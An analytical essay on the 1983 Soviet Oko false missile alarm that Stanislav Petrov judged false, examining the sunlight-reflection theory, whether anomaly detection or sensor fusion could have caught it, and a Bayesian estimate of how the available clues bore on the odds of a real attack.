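# Whether machine anomaly detection could have flagged the 1983 Soviet false missile alarm

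## What happened on 26 September 1983 and what the question asks

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet missile warning satellites reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental ballistic missile. Within minutes the reported number rose to five, but the United States had launched nothing. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite control centre that night, told his superiors that the alarm was false. After the story came out in the 1990s, he became known abroad as the man who saved the world.

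The incident also raises the question of whether a better program could have recognised the alarm as false. Petrov had little to go on beyond a report of a handful of missiles from a single new system that he did not fully trust. A better program might have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, or it might have given a wrong answer with more confidence and made it harder for a doubting officer to object. Judging which is more likely depends on what evidence reached the control centre, how the computers had already processed it, and how much of the story rests on Petrov's memory.

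### The warning system in its first year

Early warning means the sensors, computers and crews that detect a missile attack and report it to the people who decide on a response. The Soviet system of 1983 had two kinds of sensor. Radars around the edge of the country detected warheads as they rose above the horizon, which might give the leadership as much as 15 minutes of warning, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Satellites could detect a missile much sooner, because their infrared sensors looked for its plume, the rocket's hot exhaust gas. The satellite system was called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye", and the military hoped it would extend the warning to perhaps 30 minutes. Oko entered service in December 1982. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), it was not yet fully ready. It had been on duty for about nine months on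 the night of the alarm.

The new Soviet warning system gave its false alarm at a time of high tension with the West. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. NATO was about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, believed they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. In 1981, as head of the KGB, Andropov had told its officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) published the speech from Ukrainian KGB files. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that Andropov was probably the only general secretary he had served who thought an attack could come unexpectedly at any moment.

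### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov's control centre was in a bunker at Serpukhov-15, a secret military town south of Moscow. Forden and colleagues identify the satellite then watching the American missile fields as Cosmos 1382, which was approaching the highest point of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. The first reported launch came from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. A siren went off and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch".

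Petrov described the next minutes in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). He sat still for a few seconds. The system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". About a minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Imbrie and Buchanan, in *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, also count five missiles, but group the detections as one, then two more, then another two.

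The most careful reconstruction of what the crew did next is by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. Oko's computers processed the satellite data automatically, but operators could also see the picture from the same sensors, and it did not confirm a launch.

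The BBC probably describes the same observers, though it calls them satellite radar operators. They told Petrov they had registered no missiles. Their report did not formally count, because they were a support service and the rules required the duty officer to base his decision on the computer readouts.

Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a system malfunction, though he was not certain. He knew he had been right only when 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

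The military set up a high-level commission that answered to the minister of defence. Podvig writes that the commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. The usual explanation is sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov was reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. Forden and colleagues add that he believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for hardware that the military had rushed into service.

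### The alarm was already a machine's judgement

Petrov overruled a program's assessment of what a sensor had detected, although people often tell the story as a human correcting a faulty sensor. In a 2022 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig explains that once the computer classified a signal as a launch, it generated an alarm that automatically went up the chain of command, especially if there was more than one launch. The program was what we would now call a classifier, which assigns an observation to one of several known classes, such as "launch" or "background". Podvig writes that Oko's designers were particularly proud that computers, not humans, made the assessment.

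The builders had also tried to make the program cautious. Petrov recalled 28 or 29 checkpoints that a target had to pass before the alarm sounded. In 2015 he told a reporter for TIME's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017) that the builders had meant to rule out false alarms altogether. This signal passed every checkpoint, so the system gave the false alarm its highest reliability rating.

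Soviet warnings came in grades. Podvig gives "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch" as examples, so the software was already counting missiles. As far as anyone has described it, a higher count produced a graver warning. Petrov thought a count of only five made a real attack less likely, because he expected an American first strike to be enormous. The program had the same count, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it had any rule about what an American attack should look like.

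Automatic transmission also bears on what Petrov decided. The BBC's article opens by saying that he chose not to report the launches to his superiors, which would mean that the alarm stopped with him, but it later says that he phoned headquarters. Forden and colleagues thought it possible that the warnings had gone straight to the General Staff, since Petrov seemed to remember callers from there asking for more information. Podvig later wrote more firmly that the first alarm appears to have travelled through the entire chain to the General Staff's central command post, and that Petrov's assessment followed by the same route. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, also describes him as relaying the information upward as a false alarm. Most likely, senior officers received the automatic alarm before Petrov's assessment, which gave them a reason to doubt it.

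### Why Petrov doubted it

Podvig draws three reasons for doubting the alert from Petrov's own account. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, even in a tense year. A real American attack would not consist of a few missiles. And false alarms were known to happen in a system so new that its reliability was still in question. Petrov also told the BBC that the alert looked suspiciously strong and clear. He was not sure that a target could have passed every checkpoint in that night's conditions.

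Radar is the doubtful item on the list because of the timing. In an Associated Press interview, published by The Times of Israel as *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015), the reporter wrote that Petrov's decision drew on the failure of Soviet ground radar to confirm a launch, and Russia Matters reports the same. A missile from the continental United States took about 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars could detect it only for roughly the last 15. Russia Matters reports that Petrov had 10 minutes to decide. If those figures are right, the radars would have shown nothing by then, whether or not the attack was real. The lack of radar confirmation may have reassured him later in the half hour, but it could hardly have justified a quick call to headquarters.

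Petrov's training mattered at least as much as any single clue. He was an engineer and the deputy head of a department of combat algorithms, where he spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software. He also took regular 12-hour shifts at the control centre to stay familiar with the system. According to TIME, he had helped to design and install the facility. Pozdeev (2019), in *Зона ответственности* ("Zone of Responsibility"), a Russian volume on the general who commanded these troops, notes that all their units had departments for combat algorithms and programs. But Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education. He thought that any of his colleagues, trained to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm.

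Petrov's judgement is an unusual human standard for a program to meet, because he maintained the classifier and had a good idea of how it could fail. Meeting it would be harder than matching the judgement of whoever else might have been on shift.

In interviews with the BBC, the Associated Press and TIME, Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50. The evidence alone therefore did not settle what he should report, and his statements conflict about what did. In 2015 he told TIME that he did not want to be responsible for a third world war. In an Associated Press interview the same year, he said the film-makers had added that motive and insisted that he had only had time to judge how reliable the computer's information was.

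The difference matters for any comparison with a machine, because a program can estimate how likely an attack is, but someone must still choose how sure it has to be before it calls an alarm false. That choice trades false alarms against missed attacks, which are real attacks that the system fails to report or that a person dismisses.

### How good the record is

Podvig describes the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent. The remaining sources are semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile and space defence troops in 1983, disclosed the incident after the Soviet Union collapsed, and his 1993 memoir is the source for the commission's finding about lighting. A foreword in Pozdeev's volume praises the memoir as probably the first honest material on Votintsev's career, but also mentions that he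 kept no diaries, so he was writing about the alarm ten years later without any to consult. The Petrov interviews with the BBC, the Associated Press and TIME took place three decades after the alarm.

The many retellings are also not independent of one another. Russia Matters names David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* as its main source. For the events in the bunker, Podvig relies on the same book and on Hoffman's interview with Petrov, and he had helped Hoffman prepare some of the book's materials. Agreement among these accounts about what the crew saw therefore comes largely from Petrov's own recollections. The logbook might have provided a check from the night itself, but Petrov said the investigators faulted him for not writing things down as they happened.

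Some of the disagreements are minor. Forden and colleagues count nine Oko satellites in orbit, while Podvig, one of those colleagues, now says seven were operational. The two figures may both be right if two of the nine were no longer working. Accounts of how Petrov's superiors reacted also vary. Russia Matters reports that Votintsev praised Petrov at first, while the Associated Press reports that Petrov's commanding officer did not support him at the time.

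One semi-official Russian history dates the episode to July 1983. Podvig suspects an error, and every other account gives September. The date matters because the sunlight explanation depends on the Sun's position at the autumn equinox, so a false alarm in July would need another cause. The same history mentions a "stern conversation" between the minister of defence and the system's chief designer, which is consistent with senior officials having taken the failure personally.

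The broad outline is reliable enough to use. Oko raised a false alarm of multiple launches, Petrov reported it as false, and the military blamed the signal processing. A comparison with modern software would depend on finer details, such as what the operators saw and at which minute, and those details come from recollection.

### Would a confirmed alarm have led to a launch?

Podvig argues that the Soviet Union did not practise launch on warning, which means firing missiles on sensor reports alone, before any warhead has exploded. Much of the incident's fame depends on the belief that it did. By his account, Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose a strategy in which enough missiles would survive an attack to retaliate. Geography also favoured this strategy, because the Soviet Union had no radars near American territory and radar confirmation would come late.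 Podvig argues that satellites did not give the leaders significantly more time to decide.

In the procedure he describes, an alarm from Serpukhov-15 passed to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the Air Defence Forces, then to the General Staff. If the General Staff judged the alarm valid, its duty officer would set up a conference call that probably had to include the general secretary, the minister of defence and the chief of the General Staff. Together they could issue a preliminary command. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command removed that block but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and only after that could the leaders order a launch. Soviet policy shifted in the early 1980s towards launching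 while an attack was still under way, but it kept the requirement for explosions.

On this view Petrov's report helped, but three higher levels of command stood between him and any decision. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff was considering action, and he notes that alarms reached its command post fairly regularly. In 2022 he called it certain that someone above Petrov would have recognised the alarm as false, but in 2025 he called this likely. He also conceded in 2022 that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

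Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, took the opposite view of the Soviet posture. Blair (2014) writes that the Soviets followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, keeping weapons ready to launch on indications from satellites and ground radars. In interviews about the Petrov incident, he said the whole Soviet system was geared to expect an attack and to retaliate very quickly, and he called that night the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

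Blair's sentence about satellites and radars leaves open whether the leadership would have acted on satellites alone. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general and specialist on strategic forces, told the Associated Press that the leaders would have waited for the radars in any case. Dvorkin's version requires less proof than Podvig's, a radar track rather than an explosion, but the five phantom missiles would have failed either test because no radar would have found them.

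Podvig makes a stronger case than Blair about procedure. He sets out a sequence of commands, drawing on Valery Yarynich's book about nuclear command and an interview about the history of the Soviet strategic forces, while Blair's 2014 text offers only a brief assertion. But procedure is a weaker guide to what frightened people do. Documents from the National Security Archive show that senior Soviet officials genuinely feared a Western first strike that year, although the archive finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent during NATO's November exercise. If Petrov had confirmed the alarm, Soviet forces would most plausibly have moved closer to readiness, perhaps as far as the preliminary command. Chatham House identifies the same danger. The quality of the first assessment therefore mattered, whether or not it prevented a nuclear war.

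### What "better software" could mean

Three techniques come up whenever people ask whether a machine could have done Petrov's job, and they do different things.

- **A classifier** chooses among classes that its builders defined. If sunlight on a cloud resembles a plume closely enough, and the builders made no class for it, the program can file it under "launch" and attach a high confidence to the result.
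- **Anomaly detection** flags observations that differ from those the system was built or trained on. Applied to Oko, it would have added a warning that the signal was unusual, without establishing whether the cause was an attack or something harmless.
- **Sensor fusion** combines reports from several sensors into one assessment. In missile warning the classic form is to look for the same event on both satellite and radar. RAND, the American research organisation, explains that this check, known as dual phenomenology, lets operators screen out false alarms that arise in only one of the two systems. It works through independent confirmation, that is, agreement from a second sensor that does not share the first one's causes of error. Oko's visual picture was not independent in this full sense, since it came from the same satellites.

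How much any of these could have achieved depends on what else is allowed to change.

The strictest version of the question keeps the computers and data of 1983 and changes only the program. Some of the evidence Petrov cited was available in a form that a simple rule could handle: the small number of missiles, the lack of confirmation from radar, and the system's short record in service. Engineers could have written such a rule without machine learning, but it is unclear whether they would have thought of it. After the alarm, programmers rewrote the software to filter out reflections of this kind, so a fix was possible once they knew the cause, but this doesn't show that anyone could have been expected to include it in 1982. Engineers also had a reason to leave out any rule that discounts small attacks, because an enemy who learned of it could exploit it.

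A more generous version of the question applies today's methods to the data of 1983. A modern program might examine the sensor picture directly, as the operators did, and compare it with everything Oko had recorded since entering service. Those records covered less than a year and included no real attack to learn from. Nobody outside the Russian military appears to have the recorded signal, so researchers cannot run a current detector on it and publish the score. They have to reconstruct what the satellite saw and reason by analogy from how such programs behave on other unfamiliar inputs.

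The most generous version of the question also allows today's sensors. This version is the most relevant to present policy. It is also the least informative about 1983, because a second satellite with a different view of Montana could have exposed the error with ordinary software, and the improvement would then have come from the extra sensor. Russian doctrine has changed too. Podvig points out that since 2020 it has expressly listed reliable data on a missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, although he doubts that launch on warning is the preferred option even now.

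In all three versions, an officer still reads the screen. Petrov's screen showed the highest reliability rating the system could give, and his instructions were to go by it. He told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had passed the alarm on as real.

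## What the satellite saw: sunlight, clouds and viewing angle

Every Oko alarm began when a satellite tens of thousands of kilometres away detected a bright patch of infrared light near the visible edge of the Earth. Either a rocket or sunlight on a cloud can produce such a patch. Whether a program could have told them apart that night in 1983 depends on the satellite's viewing angle to Montana, the position of the Sun, and what a computer could measure in the signal.

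### How Oko looked for missiles

Oko's satellites followed long, narrow orbits and circled the Earth twice a day. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, puts the highest point of the orbit, the apogee, at about 39,700 kilometres and the lowest at about 600. RussianSpaceWeb's *US-K and US-KMO constellations* gives almost the same figures. Forden and colleagues give roughly 32,000 and 1,200 kilometres, which cannot be right because a satellite on that path would circle the Earth in under ten hours, not twelve.

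A satellite moves slowly near its apogee, so each one stayed over the same part of the world for hours. Forden and colleagues place it over northern Europe, while Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, places the typical apogee over North Africa, near 35 degrees north and 10 degrees east. From either position, the satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc.

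The designers wanted this view because Oko's sensors could pick out a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the Earth's surface. For the background to be space, the satellite has to be low in the sky as seen from the missile. If it is too high, the line of sight runs past the missile and down into cloud. Podvig gives the limiting angle α as

cos α = (R + cloud height) / (R + burnout height),

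where R is the Earth's radius, 6,378 kilometres, and burnout is the point at which the missile's motors stop. With clouds at 10 kilometres and burnout at 200 to 300 kilometres, the formula gives 14 to 17 degrees. Podvig used a slightly stricter 12 to 15 degrees in 1994 and about 12 in 2002.

By the 2002 figure, each satellite was in a useful position for about six hours a day. Four satellites could just cover the missile fields around the clock, and the full design had nine. The seven working in September 1983 would have provided about 42 satellite-hours of viewing a day, or an average of about 1.75 satellites watching the fields at any moment. According to Podvig, the designers wanted this overlap because it made it less likely that direct sunlight or reflections off clouds would blind every satellite in position at the same time.

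The choice of wavelength was a second protection against reflected sunlight. Forden and colleagues believe that the sensors used a narrow infrared band at 2.7 micrometres, where hot water vapour and carbon dioxide glow, or at 4.3 micrometres, where hot carbon dioxide does. Rocket exhaust is rich in both gases. The atmosphere contains them too, but there they are cold, so they absorb light at these wavelengths and emit little. Sunlight reflected off low cloud passes through this air twice, and the path out is very long at a grazing angle, so most of the light never reaches the satellite and the Earth looks dark.

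The same air also hides the missile at first. At 2.7 micrometres, the plume becomes visible only when the rocket reaches an altitude of 10 to 15 kilometres, and at 4.3 micrometres only at 30 to 40 kilometres. The designers accepted missing roughly the first minute of a missile's flight to reduce false alarms.

### How sunlight could have got through

Absorbing air hides low clouds from the sensor, just as it hides low rockets. Little of that air lies above a cloud top at 12 kilometres, so a sensor that can see a rocket plume at that height can also see sunlight reflected from the cloud.

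Forden and colleagues base their explanation on this weakness. They suggest that scattered high clouds lay above Malmstrom Air Force Base that day. Clouds usually reflect sunlight diffusely, in all directions. Near the autumn equinox, they argue, the Sun could line up with the missile fields and the satellite so that the clouds produced specular reflection, acting as mirrors and sending many times more light towards the sensor. On this account, one cloud after another reflected sunlight this way, and the computer counted five launches. The designers had chosen the grazing view to suppress reflected sunlight, but the explanation implies that this view greatly increased it.

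The article calls this explanation "the guess now" and later refers to its own "speculations". It cites no weather record for Montana, and its sentence about absorption begins "If there were indeed high clouds". Its supporting evidence is circumstantial, namely that the next year the Soviet Union began to keep a backup satellite in a different orbit, with another view of the same fields.

The military commission, which reportedly blamed the software, presumably had the recorded signal. In his 2002 history, Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not cope with reflections of the Sun, and he describes a programme that had suffered from software problems for years. The sunlight and software explanations are compatible, since the software could have mistaken a bright patch of reflected sunlight for a launch. How much the software was at fault depends on how unusual the reflection was.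 Even good software might have failed on an extraordinary reflection, but failure on an ordinary one would mean the software was poor. Podvig's history is not independent support for the cloud theory, because he helped to write the article that proposed it.

At 4.3 micrometres, the atmosphere hides even a rocket plume below about 30 kilometres, an altitude far above ordinary weather. Sunlit cloud could therefore have set off the alarm only if Oko used the 2.7-micrometre band, or if its filter let in some light that the atmosphere does not absorb. Researchers could check whether either was true if Russia released the sensor's specifications.

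Clouds can look very bright to such a sensor. Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), a blog post by Forden, discusses an infrared picture taken in November 2006 by a satellite watching a Delta IV rocket leave Vandenberg in California. The satellite was part of SBIRS, the system then replacing the older American warning satellites. Clouds near the edge of the Earth were much brighter in that picture than in a comparable one taken at local noon in June 2008. Forden attributes this to specular reflection, with the Sun, the Earth and the satellite almost exactly in line, and notes that the clouds were low.

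He also cautions that the picture combines several hundred seconds of images, which adds up the light from a stationary cloud but spreads the moving rocket's light over many pixels. The image is good evidence that modern sensors encounter strong cloud glint, but it comes from a different satellite on a different day, and the analyst who explained the brightness is the same one who proposed the theory about 1983.

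Alignment alone would also not explain why the false alarm occurred on only one night. Oko's satellites retraced the same path over the ground every day, so nearly the same arrangement of Sun, satellite and missile field recurred for several days in a row. The satellites had been in position to watch the American fields since early 1981. Cosmos 1382, launched in June 1982, had already passed through one autumn equinox, yet Podvig's survey of Soviet false alarms lists no similar event for September 1982. Something rarer than the alignment must have contributed, perhaps an unusual cloud or a fault in the program.

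### Where the Sun was

Forden and colleagues write that a line drawn from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom and continued into space would have met the Sun at the moment the alarm sounded. They do not show their working, but this part of the reconstruction can be tested with a calculator.

Accounts of the night say only that the alarm came shortly after midnight. Suppose that it came at 00:15 and that Moscow was on summer time, four hours ahead of Universal Time. It was then 20:15 Universal Time on 25 September, and a quarter past two in the afternoon in Montana. The Sun's height h follows from

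sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H.

Here φ is Malmstrom's latitude, 47.5 degrees. The Sun's declination δ, its angle north or south of the equator, was about −0.9 degrees two days after the equinox. The hour angle H, how far the Sun had moved past its midday position, was about 14.6 degrees. These values put the Sun 40 degrees above the horizon, and the matching formula for direction gives a bearing of 199 degrees, or south-southwest.

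The satellite's position is less certain because the article gives no orbital data for that night. The table gives results for both published descriptions of the apogee, with central Sweden representing "northern Europe".

| | Apogee as Podvig describes it | Apogee as Forden and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed position | 35°N, 10°E, at 39,700 km | 60°N, 15°E, at 32,000 km |
| Satellite as seen from Malmstrom | On the horizon, bearing 45° (northeast) | 17° up, bearing 27° (north-northeast) |
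| Angle between the extended line and the Sun | 46° | 57° |
| Tilt a mirror at Malmstrom would need to reflect the Sun to the satellite | 35° | 13° |

The published alignment is off by about 50 degrees. Moving the satellite would not fix this, because any grazing line of sight that crosses Montana from the northeast must leave close to the southwestern horizon, and the Sun was 40 degrees above that horizon. The gap is still 43 to 59 degrees if the satellite was up to two hours before or after Podvig's apogee. It shrinks to 36 degrees if the satellite was at that apogee and Moscow was only three hours ahead of Universal Time.

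The claim that the equinox mattered is no better supported. From Podvig's apogee, the Sun came no closer than about 28 degrees to the line of sight to Malmstrom at any hour that day. It set almost due west of the base some five hours after the alarm, so only a satellite almost due east of the base would have looked straight into it. Podvig worked out in 1994 that, from the latitudes of the missile fields, a satellite on a bearing of less than 55 degrees does not have the setting Sun behind its target in any season. His apogee is on a bearing of 45 degrees. From there, the Sun comes closest to the line of sight on midwinter afternoons, when it passes within about 5 degrees.

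However, a reflection does not need a straight line. A level mirror sends sunlight to a satellite when the Sun and the satellite are at equal heights on opposite bearings. On the night of the alarm, the Sun was far too high for this. A reflection would have needed a surface tilted by 35 degrees for Podvig's position, or 13 degrees for the other position. Cloud tops slope, so some patch may have had the right tilt, but a flat sheet of high cloud could not have reflected sunlight to the satellite.

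A weaker version of the theory, that high cloud produced a bright patch, is still possible. The Sun was roughly on the far side of Montana from the satellite, so sunlight had to turn through only 46 to 57 degrees to reach the satellite, and clouds generally look brighter when lit from behind. But the lighting was ordinary for early afternoon, which makes the commission's emphasis on the software more persuasive. It also means that sunlight is little help in deciding whether the alarm happened in September or in July, the date given in one semi-official Russian history.

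Better data could refine this result, but would not change the Sun's elevation. Cosmos 1382 has a number in the public satellite catalogue, and any surviving tracking records from that week would fix its position. Weather observations from Montana would show whether there was high cloud.

### A warning based on the Sun's position

The simplest addition to Oko's software would have been a routine that worked out the Sun's position and marked an alarm as suspect when the light was unfavourable. Engineers in 1983 could have written one, because it needs just the date, the time, the satellite's orbit and a few lines of trigonometry, and operators at the ground station already had to know the orbit.

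The difficulty is choosing the angle at which the warning comes on. If the engineers had followed the published theory and set the warning to come on when the Sun was within 15 degrees of the extended line of sight, it would have stayed off on 26 September, and the alarm would have kept its top rating. An operator might even have taken the absence of a warning as a reason to believe the alarm.

A limit of about 47 degrees would have included that night, if Podvig's position for the satellite is right. With that limit, the warning for a satellite near that apogee would come on every day in late September at about the hour of the alarm and stay on until sunset in Montana, roughly five hours later. It would last about four hours in midwinter and would not come on in midsummer. These figures assume that successive satellites take over near the same point in the sky, as the constellation was designed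 to do.

If the program discounted every launch report during those hours, it would also discount real launches for about a fifth of the day in autumn. American planners could exploit the rule, because they too could calculate the Sun's position and track the satellites' orbits.

Podvig's figures for direct sunlight show a similar loss of viewing time. One of the later Oko satellites, Cosmos 2217, could see the Grand Forks missile field in North Dakota for about eight hours at a stretch. For the last five of those hours, it was on bearings where the setting Sun could blind it at some time of year. Excluding those bearings would cut its useful time to between 160 and 180 minutes. The problem affects only the one or two satellites that pass their apogee around sunset.

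The warning makes more sense as a reason to compare with other data, which does little harm, than as a reason to lower the rating. The warning can't distinguish a reflection from a launch, because a missile fired on a sunny afternoon has the same Sun behind it.

### Telling a plume from a cloud

Movement is the most promising way to tell a missile from a cloud, because a missile climbs and picks up speed while a cloud stays almost where it is. The American Defense Support Program satellites, which had been flying since about 1970, used this difference in a simple way. As Forden and colleagues describe it, the satellite swept its sensor across the Earth once every 10 seconds. A filter removed the parts of the scene where brightness changed only gradually from place to place, and the satellite sent down whatever remained above a set threshold. A further step compared each bright spot with the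 same kilometre-wide square 10 seconds earlier and later. Between sweeps, a real missile usually moved into another square, while most natural false signals moved little.

Soviet computers in 1983 could have carried out every step of this procedure. Oko also had the advantage of sending essentially all its raw data to the ground, where the computers could be larger and engineers could change the program. Its picture was probably coarser. Podvig's estimate of a plausible detector implies that each pixel covered about 4.5 kilometres at the distance of Montana. Even so, a missile that climbed 100 kilometres would cross about twenty pixels.

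Satellite wobble and weather could both confuse such a test. Podvig calculates that the telescope had to hold its direction to better than 0.1 degrees, which is about 80 kilometres at that range. A small wobble could make a stationary cloud appear to move, unless the program measured movement against the stars or the edge of the Earth. In Arms Control Wonk, Forden imagines a storm front that crosses the edge of the Earth at an angle, so that sunlight catches one thundercloud after another and the bright spot seems to travel. He argues that more frequent images make it harder for a false track to resemble a missile's, because it has to look right at more points.

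Movement also poses a problem for the cloud theory. If five separate clouds caused the five false launch detections, as Forden and colleagues suggest, each bright spot should have stayed roughly in place, and a working movement test should have rejected all of them. Either Oko had no such test among Petrov's 28 or 29 checkpoints, or the test failed, or the signal was something other than a stationary reflection. Nobody has published the list of checkpoints, so we can't tell which. The crew's visual picture probably came from separate, smaller telescopes on the satellite.

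A plume's brightness also follows a characteristic pattern. The plume appears once the rocket has cleared the thickest air, and it dims or disappears between one stage burning out and the next igniting. The 2006 picture of the Delta IV shows a drop in brightness, caused partly by a 28-second gap between the two stages. Nothing would make a cloud's brightness follow this pattern. Soviet engineers could have used it only if they knew how American missiles looked from space, and they may well have known. Until 1981 the test satellites were on paths shifted to the west. In 1994 Podvig thought they were more likely watching Soviet space launches, but he later judged that they were most likely watching American test launches from Vandenberg. Either would have given the engineers recordings of real plumes. However, waiting for a stage to burn out uses up warning time, and the recordings remain secret.

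Colour would be a stronger test than brightness. A plume that has climbed past 40 kilometres should be visible at both 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, while sunlight reflected from a cloud at 12 kilometres should be visible at 2.7 but almost absent at 4.3. A program that compared the two bands could reject the cloud after a short wait, without data on the Sun's position. The satellite would have to record both bands, and there is no published evidence that Oko's main sensor did. Polarising filters, which cut glare, would also have needed new hardware. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that nobody had yet tried them for early warning.

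Engineers could also have trained the program on what Montana normally looked like. Because the raw data came to the ground, the Soviet military could build a detailed record of cloud and reflected sunlight at each hour and season. Forden and colleagues think this record later became very valuable. By September 1983 it may have gone back to early 1981, well before Oko's nine months of official duty. It would then have covered two earlier autumns, though with fewer satellites and frequent breakdowns, and would have included ordinary afternoon glare many times. A trained detector's result would have depended on whether the signal of 26 September resembled that glare, which can be determined only from the recorded signal.

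The remaining check was to compare the alarm with a second satellite's view, which required no new hardware or theory about clouds. In the full design, successive satellites reached their apogees about 160 minutes apart, so two neighbours would have seen Malmstrom from bearings 20 to 30 degrees apart. A narrow, mirror-like reflection bright enough to trigger one satellite would probably have missed the other, while a rising missile plume would have been visible to both. Seven satellites were working, so a second was often in position. Neither Podvig nor Forden and colleagues report whether a second satellite was observing Montana at a quarter past midnight, or what its data showed.

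## How much each clue should have lowered the odds of a real attack

The small number of missiles reported, the lack of visual confirmation and the warning system's short service record each made a real attack less likely, though none of the clues available at Serpukhov-15 could prove the alarm false. Bayes' theorem is the standard way to calculate how much each clue should have lowered the odds. A 1983 computer could have done the arithmetic instantly, but estimating the probabilities to put in would have been much harder.

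### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The odds are the probability that the attack is real divided by the probability that it is not, so odds of 1 mean 50% and odds of 0.01 mean about 1%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the attack is real divided by its probability if the alarm is false. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, even if the evidence seems striking.

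The calculation starts from the often-forgotten base rate, which is how often real attacks happen, regardless of any particular alarm. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that false positives far outnumber real cases.

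The same thing happens with missile warning. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose real attacks happen at a rate of 0.01 a year, and the system detects 95% of them and gives one serious false alarm a year. In an average century it would report 0.95 real attacks and 100 false ones. After the alarm alone, the odds of a real attack are therefore 0.0095 to 1, or about 1%. One serious false alarm a year is close to American experience. The data in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) imply that six alarms led to a formal threat assessment in the seven years from 1977.

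Two of the clues can then go in as likelihood ratios.

- **Only five missiles.** Suppose that 2% of real attacks would involve so few missiles, but 80% of false alarms would. The ratio is 2/80, or 1/40.
- **No visual confirmation.** Suppose that the operators would see nothing in 20% of real attacks and in 90% of false alarms. The ratio is 20/90, or 2/9.

Multiplying 0.0095 by 1/40 and then by 2/9 gives 0.000053, or about 1 in 19,000.

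On these figures, a program would have been far more certain than Petrov, who remembered the odds as 50-50. He would have had to start at odds of 180 to 1 in favour of an attack to end at 50-50 after the same two clues. He may have given the clues much less weight, or meant only that he didn't know.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the clues are independent, which they may not have been, because five real missiles would be harder to see than five hundred. If the operators would have missed a five-missile attack half the time, the second ratio becomes 5/9 and the result is about 1 in 7,600.

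Some of the evidence pointed towards a real attack. If checks of the equipment and software normally find the fault in half of all false alarms, the crew's failure to find one should have doubled the odds of an attack, from 1 in 19,000 to about 1 in 9,500. A fair program would have to count this evidence as well as the reasons for doubt, but an attack would still have been very unlikely.

### Changing the assumptions

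The result depends much more on the rates of real attacks and false alarms than on these details. The table changes only those rates, keeping the 95% detection rate and the two clues the same.

| Real attacks | Serious false alarms | Chance of a real attack after the alarm alone | Chance after both clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 a year | 1 a year | 1% | 0.005% (1 in 19,000) |
| 1 a year (crisis) | 1 a year | 49% | 0.5% |
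| 0.01 a year | 1 in 1,000 years | 90% | 5% |
| 1 a year (crisis) | 1 in 1,000 years | 99.9% | 84% |

A rate of one attack a year is less extreme than it may sound, because it applies only during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume a crisis between the United States and Russia lasts 13 to 30 days. At that rate, between 1 in 28 and 1 in 12 such crises would end in an attack.

Whether September 1983 counted as a crisis is debatable. *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett and colleagues, 2013) lists the weeks around the shooting down of the Korean airliner among the periods of heightened Soviet alert. But Podvig says that Soviet officers expected nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, and that this expectation helped Petrov dismiss the alarm. The program's output would have depended on who set the base rate. If Andropov's staff had set it, it might have been close to the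 one in the second row of the table.

The third row shows a less obvious danger, which is that operators have much more reason to believe a false alarm when false alarms are rare. The clues are the same as in the first row, but the system gives a false alarm only once in a thousand years. This system is better because it would frighten its operators a thousand times less often. But evidence that left a 1 in 19,000 chance of a real attack in the first row now leaves about 1 in 20. In a crisis, the same officer, reasoning correctly from a false alarm, would conclude that an attack was probably under way.

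In 1983 nobody had grounds for using the third row. Even if Oko had given no false alarms in its first nine months, that record would have been consistent with a true rate of up to about four false alarms a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. An officer who believed the builders had achieved their aim of no false alarms would have had almost no reason to doubt the warning.

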